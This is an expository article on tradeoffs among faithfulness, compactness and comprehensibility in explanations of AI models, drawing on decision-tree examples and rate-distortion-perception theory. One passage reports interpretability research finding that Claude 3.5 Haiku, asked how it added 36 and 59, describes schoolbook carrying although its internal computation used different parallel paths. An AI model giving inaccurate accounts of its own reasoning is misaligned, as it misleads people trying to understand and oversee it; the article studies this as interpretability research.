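# Tradeoffs between faithfulness, compactness and human comprehensibility in explanations of AI models

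## What are the three qualities, and how is each measured?

An explanation of an AI model is a description, in words, rules, features or diagrams, from which a reader should learn how the model behaves or works. People want explanations because most modern models are too large to follow directly. A neural network is a very long list of numbers, and its developers can print them all without learning why it rejected a particular loan application. Three qualities matter in almost any explanation. Faithfulness is how closely it matches the model, compactness is how short it is, and comprehensibility is how well a given reader can understand and use it. Researchers often report that these qualities conflict. It is less clear whether anyone has proved that improving one must worsen the others, or whether the conflicts come from the methods in use.

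A small medical classifier shows the conflict. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) trained random forests on six public datasets. One dataset describes 683 breast tumours by nine features and labels each tumour benign or malignant. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests in which every path ends in a "leaf" that gives the class, and a random forest is a set of such trees that decides by majority vote. Each forest had ten trees, with at most three tests on any path, and the breast-cancer forests averaged about 61 leaves across their ten trees. Suppose one of these forests classifies a tumour as malignant and a doctor asks why.

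One answer is the forest itself. It is exact by definition and fairly short, but it is hard to read because the doctor has to run up to thirty tests and count ten votes, and the combined rule isn't written out anywhere. Another answer is a single tree that gives the same class as the forest on every possible input. The doctor follows only one path, but the smallest such tree has about 890 leaves. The last answer is a pruned tree, which Vidal and colleagues made by taking an exact tree and deleting every split that had training examples on only one side. It has about 36 leaves and is easy to read, but it can disagree with the forest in regions with no training examples.

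| Description of the forest (breast-cancer data, averages over ten runs) | Leaves | Depth | Matches the forest on every input? | Accuracy on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forest itself | 61.1 | at most 3 per tree | yes | 95.3% |
| Exact tree with the fewest leaves | 890.1 | 18.0 | yes | 95.3% |
| Exact tree with the least depth and, at that depth, the fewest leaves | 1,042.3 | 12.5 | yes | 95.3% |
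| Exact tree built for least depth alone | 2,279.4 | 12.5 | yes | 95.3% |
| Pruned tree | 35.9 | 9.1 | no | 94.6% |

The breast-cancer forest is an unfavourable case, though. On three of the six datasets, the smallest exact tree had fewer leaves than the forest it replaced. For example, it had 39 leaves against 47 on credit data from the company FICO, and 12 against 43 on a set of astronomical signals. For those forests, the exact tree is also shorter and easier to follow. Any claim of a tradeoff therefore has to specify which models it covers.

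### Faithfulness

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. Mechanistic faithfulness, which the paper calls explanatory faithfulness, is the extent to which the explanation's intermediate steps match the model's activations (the numbers a network computes at each layer) over some distribution of inputs. Giving the same outputs is therefore not enough for mechanistic faithfulness if the explanation uses a different algorithm from the model.

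Arithmetic gives a clean case of the two coming apart. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers at that AI company traced the internal computation of their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found two paths running in parallel, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. When a user asks Claude how it reached 95, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That account predicts the right output, so it is behaviourally faithful here, and it is wrong about the mechanism. (Anthropic cautions that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, so the two-path account is itself partial.)

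Many algorithms can compute the same function, so correct outputs are weak evidence that an explanation has the mechanism right. An explanation that matches the model exactly at every step will also get the output right. If it matches only approximately, the output can still be wrong, because small errors in early steps can grow.

Judging mechanistic faithfulness also requires choosing a level of description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. A neural network's implementation is already fully known, since it is matrix multiplication with known weights, so the explanation must supply the algorithm. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) makes this checkable by requiring that a reader could rebuild each component's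 behaviour from its explanation, to within a chosen error. This rules out empty answers, such as calling a component "a mathematical function", which is true of every component.

Behavioural faithfulness is easiest to measure when the explanation can make predictions itself, as the pruned tree can. One runs the model and the explanation on the same inputs and averages their disagreement. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Chen, Subhash and colleagues, 2022) traces this score to work from 1995. Many explanations make no predictions until somebody interprets them. For these, *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) uses two probabilities, consistency and sufficiency. Suppose a classifier labels the landscape in a photograph "savannah", and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency is the probability that another picture with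 the same explanation gets the same label. Sufficiency is the probability that another picture containing a zebra gets the same label, even if its own explanation mentions a baobab tree instead.

Consistency is the accuracy of a simple decoding program that receives only the explanation and guesses a label at random, in proportion to how often each label occurs with that explanation. A system that "explained" each label with its own arbitrary code number would have perfect consistency, although no person could learn anything from it.

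Both probabilities depend on which inputs occur in practice. Dasgupta and colleagues note that an explanation of an animal recogniser might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. Similarly, the pruned tumour tree agrees with the forest on every training example and fails only on inputs unlike any of them.

A large family of methods explains a single output by scoring the input features or selecting the important ones. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three standard tests of such explanations:

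- Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in the model's score that the feature weights predict and the actual change, when someone perturbs the input.
- Sufficiency, in a different sense from that of Dasgupta and colleagues, is how far the model's score falls when only the selected features remain. A small fall is good.
- Comprehensiveness, which has nothing to do with comprehensibility, is how far the score falls when someone removes the selected features. A large fall is good.

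They prove that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, a hypothetical lender's model approves applicants who have either a high income and large savings, or a long job history and good collateral. For an applicant who has all four, an explanation that names income and savings scores perfectly on sufficiency, because those two facts alone secure approval. It scores zero on comprehensiveness, because without them the applicant still qualifies by the other route. An explanation that names income and job history gets the opposite scores, because those two facts alone don't secure approval but removing them blocks both routes.

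Shanklin and colleagues attribute this to the word "faithfulness" rather than to measurement error. In their view, the word leaves open which comparisons to run, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results, and the setting has to justify those choices. Their case study is the notice that United States lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to list the "principal reasons". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly argues that, for language models, different proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results. A theorem about behavioural faithfulness is therefore about one particular score and may not hold for another.

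### Compactness

Compactness is measured by counting, and the difficulty is choosing what to count. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) lists the number of features, the average path length in a decision tree, the number of rules, and the overlap of information within the explanation. For a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have to change to change the output, the measure is the number of changes. The full-length version of *What Makes a Good Explanation?* adds the number of single conditions in a set of rules (such as "age is at least 50") and the number of distinct concepts, or "cognitive chunks". For accounts of a network's internals, the natural unit is a component or a connection between components. Bits are the most general unit, because any explanation can be written as a string of them.

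These counts can rank trees differently. In the tumour example, the exact tree with the fewest leaves has 890 leaves and a depth of 18.0. An exact tree can have a depth of only 12.5, but it then needs at least 1,042 leaves, about 17% more. Depth limits how many tests a doctor must follow for one patient, while the number of leaves reflects the size of the whole description. Which exact tree is "shortest" therefore depends on which of the two matters.

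Some explanations give every feature a little weight, so counting features doesn't measure how compact they are. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, take each feature's share of the total weight and compute the entropy of those shares, which measures how evenly the weight is spread. The entropy is zero when one feature has all the weight. With eight equally weighted features, it is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.08. The full-length *What Makes a Good Explanation?* warns that entropy is easy to compute but may not match what people find complex.

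### Comprehensibility

Comprehensibility depends on both the explanation and the reader, so measuring it requires a reader and a task. One measure is simulatability, the reader's ability to predict the model's outputs on new inputs after seeing the explanation. Other tests record how long the reader takes to answer questions about the model, or whether the reader can detect errors, such as a prediction that rests on an irrelevant feature. The easiest method is to ask people to rate how clear or satisfying they found the explanation. None of these scores can be computed from the text of the explanation alone. A program can replace the person, but the score then measures the program's understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts the reader already has and on what the reader wants to do with the explanation.

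Ratings tend to measure plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how convincing an explanation is to people, as opposed to how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing the words an explanation highlights with those human annotators highlighted, or by asking people directly. Neither method checks whether the reader has learned anything about the model. Claude's story about carrying the one is highly plausible because most readers learned to add that way, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know where the model's addition might fail.

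Conversely, an explanation can be easy to understand even when the reason it gives is a bad one. Suppose a classifier flags chest X-rays as abnormal whenever a certain hospital's stamp appears in the corner. A doctor would think that a terrible reason for a diagnosis, but would easily understand the explanation and could use it to predict the classifier's output every time.

An explanation can also be short without being comprehensible. Running the file that stores the tumour forest through a standard compression program makes it shorter and loses nothing, but nobody can read the result. Gauderis and colleagues account for this in their theory by measuring separately how much is needed to describe the model's parts and their wiring, and how much is needed to connect those parts to concepts a person has. A rewrite can reduce the first amount and increase the second, for instance by replacing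 parts that match human concepts with fewer parts that don't.

Researchers still use length as a stand-in because it is easy to compute. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) calls conciseness one of the most common proxies for interpretability, but holds that only tests with people can evaluate interpretability itself. Suzuki and Wang (2026) give a better reason for using length in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. They argue that shortness is necessary for interpretability, though not sufficient, because people can read and remember only so much. If no explanation that meets certain conditions can be short, then none can be interpretable. This argument is sound, but it applies only to explanations too long for people to take in. Below that limit, a longer explanation may well be easier to use, as the 890-leaf tree probably is for a doctor with a single patient.

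### Tools from information theory

The proofs in this field use measures of length and error from information theory and the theory of computation. A coin that lands heads one time in ten can illustrate most of these measures.

**Entropy** is the average number of bits per outcome that the best exact code needs. The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p, so heads carries 3.32 bits and tails 0.15 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal:

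H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

This coin's entropy is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.469 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin.

**Mutual information** is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains once Y is known. If a witness reports the flips of a fair coin and is wrong at random one time in ten, each report carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the flip. Reversible scrambling doesn't change mutual information. A losslessly compressed file carries exactly as much information about a model as the readable original, so mutual information can't be used to detect a loss of comprehensibility.

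**The rate-distortion function**, due to Claude Shannon, gives the fewest bits per outcome (the rate) that allow reconstruction with an average error (the distortion) of at most D:

R(D) = the minimum of I(X;X̂) over all ways of producing a reconstruction X̂ with average error at most D

If the error D is the share of flips reconstructed wrongly, the formula for the biased coin is R(D) = H(0.1) − H(D) for D up to 0.1, where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. A long run of flips takes 0.469 bits per flip with no errors, 0.388 with 1% wrong, and 0.183 with 5% wrong. At 10%, no bits are needed, because the receiver can write "tails" every time.

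**Description length** is the number of bits needed to state something in a fixed language. A description often has two parts, a general rule and a list of corrections. For example, one can describe the tumour forest exactly by giving the pruned tree and listing the regions where the forest disagrees with it. Gauderis and colleagues treat the length of the rule as the explanation's complexity and the length of the corrections as its lack of faithfulness.

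**Kolmogorov complexity** is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string that repeats "01" half a million times has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million fair coin flips almost always needs a program nearly a million bits long. Unlike entropy, which describes a random source, Kolmogorov complexity describes a particular string. Changing the programming language changes its value by at most a constant, and no algorithm can compute it in general.

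### What would count as a three-way tradeoff

The curve R(D) is a good example of a proved tradeoff. It strictly decreases between zero and 10% error, and no code can do better than the curve. A sender already on the curve can therefore reduce the error only by using more bits.

Most reported conflicts between qualities of explanations do not come from such a boundary. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around a single input, minimises the sum of that model's local error and a penalty on complexity, with a weight that the user sets. The weight shows that LIME's designers expected a conflict, but it does not show that every method must face one. The full-length *What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes the tension between faithfulness and complexity without proving it. It also notes the obvious exception of a model simple enough to read, which is its own explanation and is therefore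 both faithful and simple.

The same survey covers methods that explain an image classifier with a map of the pixels that mattered. Averaging several such maps gives a cleaner picture. One group of researchers found that averaging made the maps less faithful, but another proved that it makes them more faithful under certain assumptions. Where those assumptions hold, averaging can make a map both cleaner and more faithful, so the original maps were not the best attainable. Comparing explanations cannot establish a tradeoff between two qualities if the explanations could still be improved on both.

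To test for a tradeoff between two qualities, we hold the model, the inputs, the language of the explanation and the reader fixed, and consider every possible explanation. A tradeoff is proved only if, at the best attainable points, improving one quality must worsen the other. Some measures already have a form that suits this test. "Effective complexity", for example, is the smallest number of features one can keep while the expected loss from discarding the rest stays below a set tolerance. Like R(D), it is a minimum length for a given error, and a proof would have to show that it rises as the tolerance shrinks.

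Let L(F, C) be the length of the shortest explanation that reaches at least faithfulness F and comprehensibility C. A three-way tradeoff holds over some range if L rises with F when C is fixed, and with C when F is fixed. This makes sense only if the three measures are defined separately. If length stands in for comprehensibility, as it does in Suzuki and Wang's proof, then C and L are the same quantity, and the result cannot show a tradeoff between them. If the only score is simulatability, meaning how well a reader can predict the model, a low score may mean either that the explanation is false or that it is unreadable. Compression theory has a proved result of the required form, the rate-distortion-perception function, whose third requirement is that reconstructions look like real data. Reconstructing a series of coin flips as an unbroken run of tails would fail that requirement.

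## How does a third constraint change the best lossy code?

A code that minimises average error often produces output that looks unlike real data. In image compression and restoration, the methods with the smallest error gave blurrier pictures than methods with larger errors. Many engineers blamed the error measure and looked for one closer to human vision. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that a better measure cannot solve the problem in general. If the damage to a picture is irreversible, minimising some error measure may happen to give natural-looking output for one kind of picture and one kind of damage, but it may no longer do so after an arbitrarily small change in either.

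Suppose a signal is always −1, 0 or 1 and arrives with random noise added. The estimate with the least squared error is a weighted average of the three values, such as 0.4, which the real signal never takes. Blur arises in the same way, as an average of all the sharp pictures that fit the data. Choosing the most probable value avoids averaging, but it can still distort how often each value appears. In Blau and Michaeli's example, if −1 and 1 are each more than about 1.65 times as common as 0, the most probable value is never 0.

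One way to measure how natural the output looks is to ask how often an observer who sees one item could correctly guess whether it is real or came from the algorithm. If both are equally likely, the best possible success rate is ½ + ½ × TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of real items and outputs. For two coins, TV is the difference in how often they come up heads. This measure depends on the distribution of outputs as a whole and ignores accuracy, so a decoder that ignored its input and returned random real photographs would score perfectly.

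### The rate-distortion-perception function

Two years later, Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, added this requirement to Shannon's rate-distortion function:

R(D,P) = the minimum of I(X;X̂) over all ways of producing a reconstruction X̂ with average error at most D and d(p_X, p_X̂) at most P

Here p_X and p_X̂ are the distributions of the source and the reconstruction, and d is any measure of the difference between distributions that is zero only when they are equal. The limit on d is the perception constraint. Setting P = 0 requires perfect realism, meaning the two distributions are identical, and removing the limit recovers R(D). Nobody has settled which d best matches human perception, but the main theorems hold for nearly every choice of d.

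For the coin that lands heads one time in ten, the all-tails code needs no bits at an allowed error of 10%. Perfect realism, however, requires one output in ten to be heads. A decoder with no information about the real tosses could meet this requirement by tossing its own biased coin, but it would be wrong 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). Reducing the error to 10% therefore requires some information about the real tosses.

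The two requirements determine how often the code makes each kind of error. On average, 100 tosses contain 10 heads. The decoder prints heads for 5 of them, misses the other 5, and prints heads for 5 tosses that landed tails. The mutual information between source and output is then 0.469 + 0.469 − 0.848 = 0.090 bits per toss, where 0.848 is the entropy of the four combinations of source and output. Blau and Michaeli's closed formula for a biased coin gives the same value and the other entries below.

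| Allowed error | Bits per toss, no constraint | Bits, if heads frequency is within 5 points of the truth | Bits, perfect realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| 1% | 0.388 | 0.388 | 0.396 |
| 5% | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.223 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| 15% | 0 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 18% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The looser constraint requires no extra bits up to a 5% error, because the ordinary code still produces heads 5.6% of the time at that point. It requires extra bits only once the ordinary code produces heads even less often. Perfect realism requires extra bits at every error level between 0 and 18%.

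### The general theorems

Blau and Michaeli proved that this behaviour is typical. R(D,P) never increases when D or P increases, because a looser limit allows every code the tighter limit did, and possibly a better one.

R(D,P) is also convex if d is convex in its second argument, as most common choices are. The proof uses a mixture of two codes, one chosen with probability λ and the other with probability 1 − λ. The mixture's average error is the weighted average of the two codes' errors. Its distance from the source distribution is at most the weighted average of their distances, and its mutual information is at most the weighted average of their rates. The best code at the intermediate point needs no more bits than the mixture. Convexity means that, at a fixed error, each equal step toward perfect realism takes at least as many extra bits as the one before. In the coin example at 10% error,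 moving from no heads to 5% heads takes 0.040 extra bits, and moving from 5% to 10% takes another 0.050.

According to the theorem that establishes a tradeoff, the rate-distortion curve must rise somewhere under perfect realism if some of the source's values are worse blind guesses than others. A value is a worse blind guess if guessing it every time, whatever the source produces, gives a larger average error. With zero bits, a decoder's output is independent of the source, so it can reach the smallest possible zero-bit error only by outputting nothing but best blind guesses. Perfect realism requires the output to include every value that the source takes, including the worse guesses, so reaching that same error with perfect realism takes a positive number of bits.

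The third constraint doesn't raise the rate for every source. A fair coin violates the condition, because heads and tails are equally good blind guesses. The ordinary code for a fair coin already outputs heads half the time, so the curve doesn't rise and R(D,0) = R(D). Blau and Michaeli present the condition as sufficient, not necessary, so a tradeoff might still exist when it is violated, under another error measure or source distribution.

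For squared error they also bounded the price. Perfect realism at error D needs no more bits than ordinary compression at error D/2:

R(D,0) ≤ R(D/2)

The proof constructs a decoder that achieves this. Start with the best ordinary code, whose output X̂ is the average of all source values compatible with the message. Then replace X̂ by a random draw X̃ from the distribution of the source given X̂, a step called posterior sampling. Averaged over all messages, these draws have exactly the source distribution, so realism is perfect. Given the message, the true value X and the draw X̃ are two independent samples from the same distribution, and the expected squared gap between two such samples is twice the variance:

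E‖X − X̃‖² = 2 E‖X − E[X|X̂]‖² = 2D

The extra step uses only what the decoder already has, so it needs no more bits. Perfect realism therefore at most doubles the squared error at a fixed rate.

### Why the form of the constraint decides its price

*On Perceptual Lossy Compression* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proved that the squared error exactly doubles. *Universal Rate-Distortion-Perception Representations for Lossy Compression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) derived a formula for Gaussian sources that usually gives a much smaller increase. Both results are correct, but they make different assumptions about what has to look real and whether the encoder and decoder share random numbers.

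If a source emits independent numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the best guess with no bits is always 0, and the average squared error is 1. With one bit per number, coded in long blocks, the error falls to 0.25. The reconstructed numbers have a variance of only 0.75, so they cluster too closely around 0.

Symbol-level realism requires each reconstructed number, taken by itself, to have the right distribution. Zhang and colleagues measure the difference between distributions by the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the least average squared change that turns one distribution into the other. For rate R, the lowest error is

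D(R,P) = 2^(−2R) + [(1 − √(1 − 2^(−2R)) − √P)₊]²

where the subscript + means that a negative value counts as zero. At one bit and P = 0, this is 0.25 + 0.134² ≈ 0.268. The decoder only has to multiply the ordinary reconstruction by about 1.155, which restores the variance to 1.

Sequence-level realism is stricter because a whole block of reconstructed numbers must have the same joint distribution as a block of real ones. Qu, Chen and colleagues (2025) solved this case for squared error in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory for the Quadratic Wasserstein Space*. If the encoder and decoder share no random numbers, the lowest error is D(R) + [(√D(R) − √P)₊]², where D(R) is the lowest error of an ordinary code. At P = 0, the lowest error is 2D(R), which here is 0.50.

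At 1 bit, requiring the output to look exactly like the source raises the error by 7% if the requirement applies to individual symbols, and by 100% if it applies to whole sequences. To keep the error at 0.25, the rate must rise from 1 bit to about 1.05 bits for symbol-level realism, and to 1.5 bits for sequence-level realism. At 3 bits, symbol-level realism adds only 0.4% to the error, while sequence-level realism still doubles it.

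The size of the codebook explains the difference. At one bit per number, a block of n numbers has 2ⁿ possible messages, so a decoder without randomness can output at most 2ⁿ different blocks. Each position can still take the full range of values across those blocks. But real blocks don't come from a fixed list, and a test that looks at whole blocks could detect that the decoder's do. To pass such a test, the decoder has to add random variation. If it generates the variation on its own, the variation is unrelated to the source and counts as error.

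Qu and colleagues show why the added error must be exactly as large as the existing error. If some code's averaged output were closer to the source distribution than D(R), the mapping from source blocks to outputs at that smaller distance would itself be a code of the same rate with an error below D(R), which is impossible by definition. The decoder therefore has to add at least D(R) to the code's existing error of D(R).

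The two forms of realism differ even more for a fair coin. With 10% errors allowed, the ordinary code needs 0.531 bits per toss, and symbol-level realism needs no more. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff Based on the Conditional-Distribution Perception Measure* (Salehkalaibar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has a formula for sequence-level realism without shared randomness, which gives about 0.702 bits. A code can reach this rate by using the extra bits to describe the tosses with only 5.3% errors, then having the decoder flip a further 5.3% at random so that the output looks random.

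### Common randomness

Common randomness is a supply of random numbers that the encoder and decoder share in advance and that carries no information about the source. They can use it to choose one of many codebooks, which the encoder then searches for the best match to the source. Across many choices of codebook, the output varies as widely as real data, but the encoder picks it to be close to the source each time, so the variation is much less harmful than noise that the decoder adds alone.

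Qu and colleagues' formula shows how much this helps the Gaussian source at one bit per number, under perfect sequence-level realism:

| Shared random bits per number | Squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| Unlimited | 0.268 |

The first bit of shared randomness removes more than three quarters of the avoidable error. With unlimited shared randomness, sequence-level realism imposes no greater penalty than symbol-level realism.

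Blau and Michaeli proved that no code can use fewer bits than R(D,P), but not that codes can reach it. In *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, Chen and Khisti (2026) review later proofs that they can. In 2021 Theis and Wagner showed that codes can reach R(D,P) with unlimited common randomness. In 2022 Chen and co-workers showed that, under the symbol-level constraint, codes can reach it without common randomness, and that when P is above zero the encoder and decoder can both be deterministic. These results apply to long blocks. For coding one item at a time, Zhang and colleagues give an upper bound of R + log(R + 1) + 5 bits, whose overhead can exceed R when R is small.

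The theory is less complete for sequence-level realism. According to Chen and Khisti, a full characterisation exists only for squared error combined with the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. In that case, the rate generally differs from R(D,P) when shared randomness is limited. The 0.090 bits for the biased coin therefore apply to symbol-level realism, or to sequence-level realism with unlimited shared randomness. Sequence-level realism could require more bits when shared randomness is limited.

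How much common randomness a real system has is partly a matter of interpretation. Zhang and colleagues point out that a sender and receiver can imitate common randomness by agreeing on a random seed beforehand. Stavrou, Serra and Kountouris (2026), in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, call an unlimited supply of it "rather idealized", since real systems rely on finite seeds or have to transmit the randomness. They argue that theorems for limited randomness describe practice better, including compression with generative neural networks, which uses small shared seeds or deterministic decoders.

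Salehkalaibar and colleagues study a stricter form of realism, which compares the source and the reconstruction separately for each message that the encoder might send. To achieve perfect realism (P = 0) under this definition, the decoder must sample from the posterior, because its output must have the same distribution as the source values that could have produced the message. They solved the case without shared randomness. Perfect realism here doubles the squared error, as it does under ordinary sequence-level realism.

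Video coding involves a similar choice. Chen and Khisti describe work that compares matching each frame's distribution separately with matching the joint distribution of all frames so far. Joint matching gives smoother motion, but errors in early frames persist because a realistic continuation has to agree with the earlier frames. Frame-by-frame matching leaves the decoder freer to correct those errors.

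### How the best code itself changes

The constraint can change which parts of the source receive bits. A source may have several independent Gaussian components with different variances, such as the coarse shapes and fine textures of an image. The ordinary solution, reverse water-filling, sets a common error level and gives no bits to any component whose variance is below it. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (Qian, Salehkalaibar and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the error limit and the perception constraint both bind, every component receives some bits, however small its variance.

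For example, a source might have two components, with variances 1 and 0.1, and a code might have one bit to divide between them. The ordinary code gives the whole bit to the strong component, and the total error is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. Under perfect realism, the decoder can't output zeros for the weak component and has to produce variation instead. If it has no information about that component, the variation is unrelated to the truth, and the component's error doubles to 0.2. A fraction of a bit makes the variation partly follow the truth. By Qian and colleagues' formulas, the best split is about 0.94 bits for the strong component and 0.06 for the weak one, which gives a total error of 0.437, compared with 0.468 if the strong component keeps the whole bit.

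This result assumes either symbol-level realism or unlimited common randomness. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Vector Gaussian Sources with Limited Common Randomness*, found that ordinary water-filling remains optimal under sequence-level realism with no common randomness. Realism here doubles whatever error remains, so the best encoder is still the one that minimises that error. In the example, the weak component would again get no bits, and the total error would be 2 × 0.35 = 0.70.

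By the same reasoning, one encoder can serve many decoders. Zhang and colleagues call an encoder's output a universal representation if different decoders can use it to reach different balances of error and realism. For a single Gaussian source under their constraint, one encoder covers the entire tradeoff without a higher bit rate, and the decoders differ only in how much they scale the output. For sequence-level realism without common randomness, Qu and colleagues show that universality holds for any source with finite variance. The encoder minimises squared error and does not depend on P. The decoder blends the ordinary averaged output with a posterior sample, in proportions that depend on P. For the Gaussian source at one bit, an equal blend covers half the distance to perfect realism but raises the error only a quarter of the way from 0.25 to 0.50, to 0.3125.

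In other settings universality is only approximate. Zhang and colleagues show that reusing an ordinary encoder for perfect realism gives an error at most twice the best attainable, and at most half the source variance above it. For several Gaussian components with limited common randomness, Wang and colleagues allocate the bits by ordinary water-filling and then distribute the shared randomness. This encoder works for every level of realism, with an error at most about 33% above the optimum. In the two-component example with unlimited common randomness, the method gives the 0.468 mentioned above, about 7% above the optimum.

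Experiments with neural networks agree with the theory, at least on small images. Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder for one balance of error and realism, froze it, and trained new decoders for other balances. On handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers, the frozen encoder performed only slightly worse than encoders trained for each balance. *Universal Representations for Classification-enhanced Lossy Compression* (2025) reports the same for handwritten digits. Yan and colleagues concluded that one can train the encoder on squared error alone and then train a separate decoder purely for realism. To train the decoder, a second network compares its output with real images while also receiving the encoder's message.

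The decoder gains realism by adding invented detail. In the coin example with 10% errors, half of the heads in the output are false, although the total number of heads is right. Posterior sampling also invents detail, by replacing an average, which shows where information is missing, with one specific possibility. The output doesn't show which details came from the message and which the decoder made up. The sample can't contain more information about the source than the message did.

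Blau and Michaeli saw this when they trained 98 encoder-decoder pairs on handwritten digits, at different rates and with different weights on realism. At 2 bits per image, the encoder can send only four messages. The decoders trained only to minimize error produced four blurry shapes. Those trained for realism produced a different, sharp digit each time, but most of the outputs were not the digit the encoder had received. An error measure that also compares features from inside a neural network weakened the tradeoff but did not remove it.

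### When the constraint helps a later task

Invented detail can help even when the output is used for something other than viewing. *The Hidden Perception Constraint in Task-Aware Compression* (Liyanaarachchi, Akkoc and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a sender compresses data for a receiver whose classifier was built for a different kind of data, and the sender can't change the classifier. A perception constraint helps here by requiring the output to resemble the data that the classifier handles well, which may differ greatly from the source.

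In the main experiment, the source was photographs of house-number digits, and the receiver's classifier was trained only on handwritten digits. It misclassified 0.8% of handwritten digits but 89% of the photographs, close to the 90% expected from random guessing. The sender had a different classifier, with 92% accuracy on the photographs. The sender transmitted only the compressed image in one version, and in another it also transmitted its classifier's prediction, which took about 3.3 bits.

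Training the decoder to produce images distributed like handwritten digits of the matching class substantially reduced the receiver's errors in both versions, and sending the verdict reduced them further. Training it to match the distribution of the original photographs, which is realism in Blau and Michaeli's sense, left the error at about 90%, however heavily the training weighted realism. The benefit therefore came from matching the distribution that the receiver could handle.

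Liyanaarachchi and colleagues also prove that the receiver's error is at most the error of the best possible classifier on the source, plus a multiple of the receiver's error on familiar data, plus the average mismatch between the output and the familiar data in each class. If we treat the sender's classifier as the best possible one, their measured values give a bound of about 8.7% plus the mismatch.

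The gain depends on keeping the error limit reasonably tight. In a harder version of the experiment, the sender had no class information and could only match handwritten digits as a whole. Closer matching reduced the receiver's mistakes when the error limit was moderate but increased them when it was very loose. The mistakes increased because the decoder produced convincing handwritten digits unrelated to the photograph, which the receiver's classifier could read easily but which led it to the wrong answer.

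## Does the compression result carry over to explanations?

Explaining a model resembles lossy compression. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) describe an explanation of a network's activations as a message to a friend, who must rebuild the activations from it to within a set tolerance. Gauderis and colleagues also treat interpretability as a rate-distortion problem, that of finding the least complex explanation that stays above a required level of faithfulness.

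| In compression | In explanation |
|---|---|
| Source | What the reader does not yet know about the model, such as its outputs or its internal state on some input |
| Encoder | The explainer, a person or a program |
| Code, and its rate in bits | The explanation, and its length |
| Decoder | The reader |
| Reconstruction | What the reader then predicts or believes about the model |
| Distortion | The error in those predictions |
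| Perception constraint | A limit on the reader's predictions, not on the text |

Shannon's limit carries over to explanations. Suppose the source is a model's decisions on a batch of loan applications, and the reader learns about them only from the explanation. If the explanation conveys fewer than R(D) bits, the reader's average error will stay above D, regardless of who the reader is or what language the explanation uses.

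In compression, an engineer designs the decoder together with the encoder, so the decoder always interprets the code as intended. An explainer can't design the reader, whose predictions can be wrong because the explanation is false or because the reader misunderstood it.

### The perception constraint applies to the output, not the code

The perception constraint in R(D,P) restricts the distribution of the reconstructions but not the code. This suits images, because people look at the decoded picture and never at the compressed file. An explanation, however, corresponds to the code, and people read it directly.

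The output of the best code should look like random bits, and so be unreadable, because a further code could use any regular pattern to shorten it. This was long folklore among information theorists. According to *Finite-Block-Length Analysis in Classical and Quantum Information Theory* (2016), Han proved it for long blocks, using relative entropy per symbol to measure the gap from uniform randomness, and also proved that it fails under the stricter total variation distance.

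Applying the perception constraint to the reader's predictions doesn't help. Suppose a model rejects 10% of applicants and the explanation is "it approves almost everyone". The reader predicts approval every time and is wrong in 10% of cases. The constraint would require the reader to predict rejection for one applicant in ten, which takes either more information or more mistakes, as in the coin example. But the explanation was already easy to read. The theorem still holds here, but it concerns the realism of the predictions and has no bearing on comprehensibility.

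We also can't treat the text as the decoder's output, because R(D,P) compares the distribution of the output with that of the source, and activations are numbers while explanations are words. Liyanaarachchi and colleagues relaxed this by comparing the output with data that the receiver's classifier could handle, which is the closest the compression results come to comprehensibility. But their output was still an image, so its error could be measured directly against the original, whereas a sentence has no such error until somebody interprets it.

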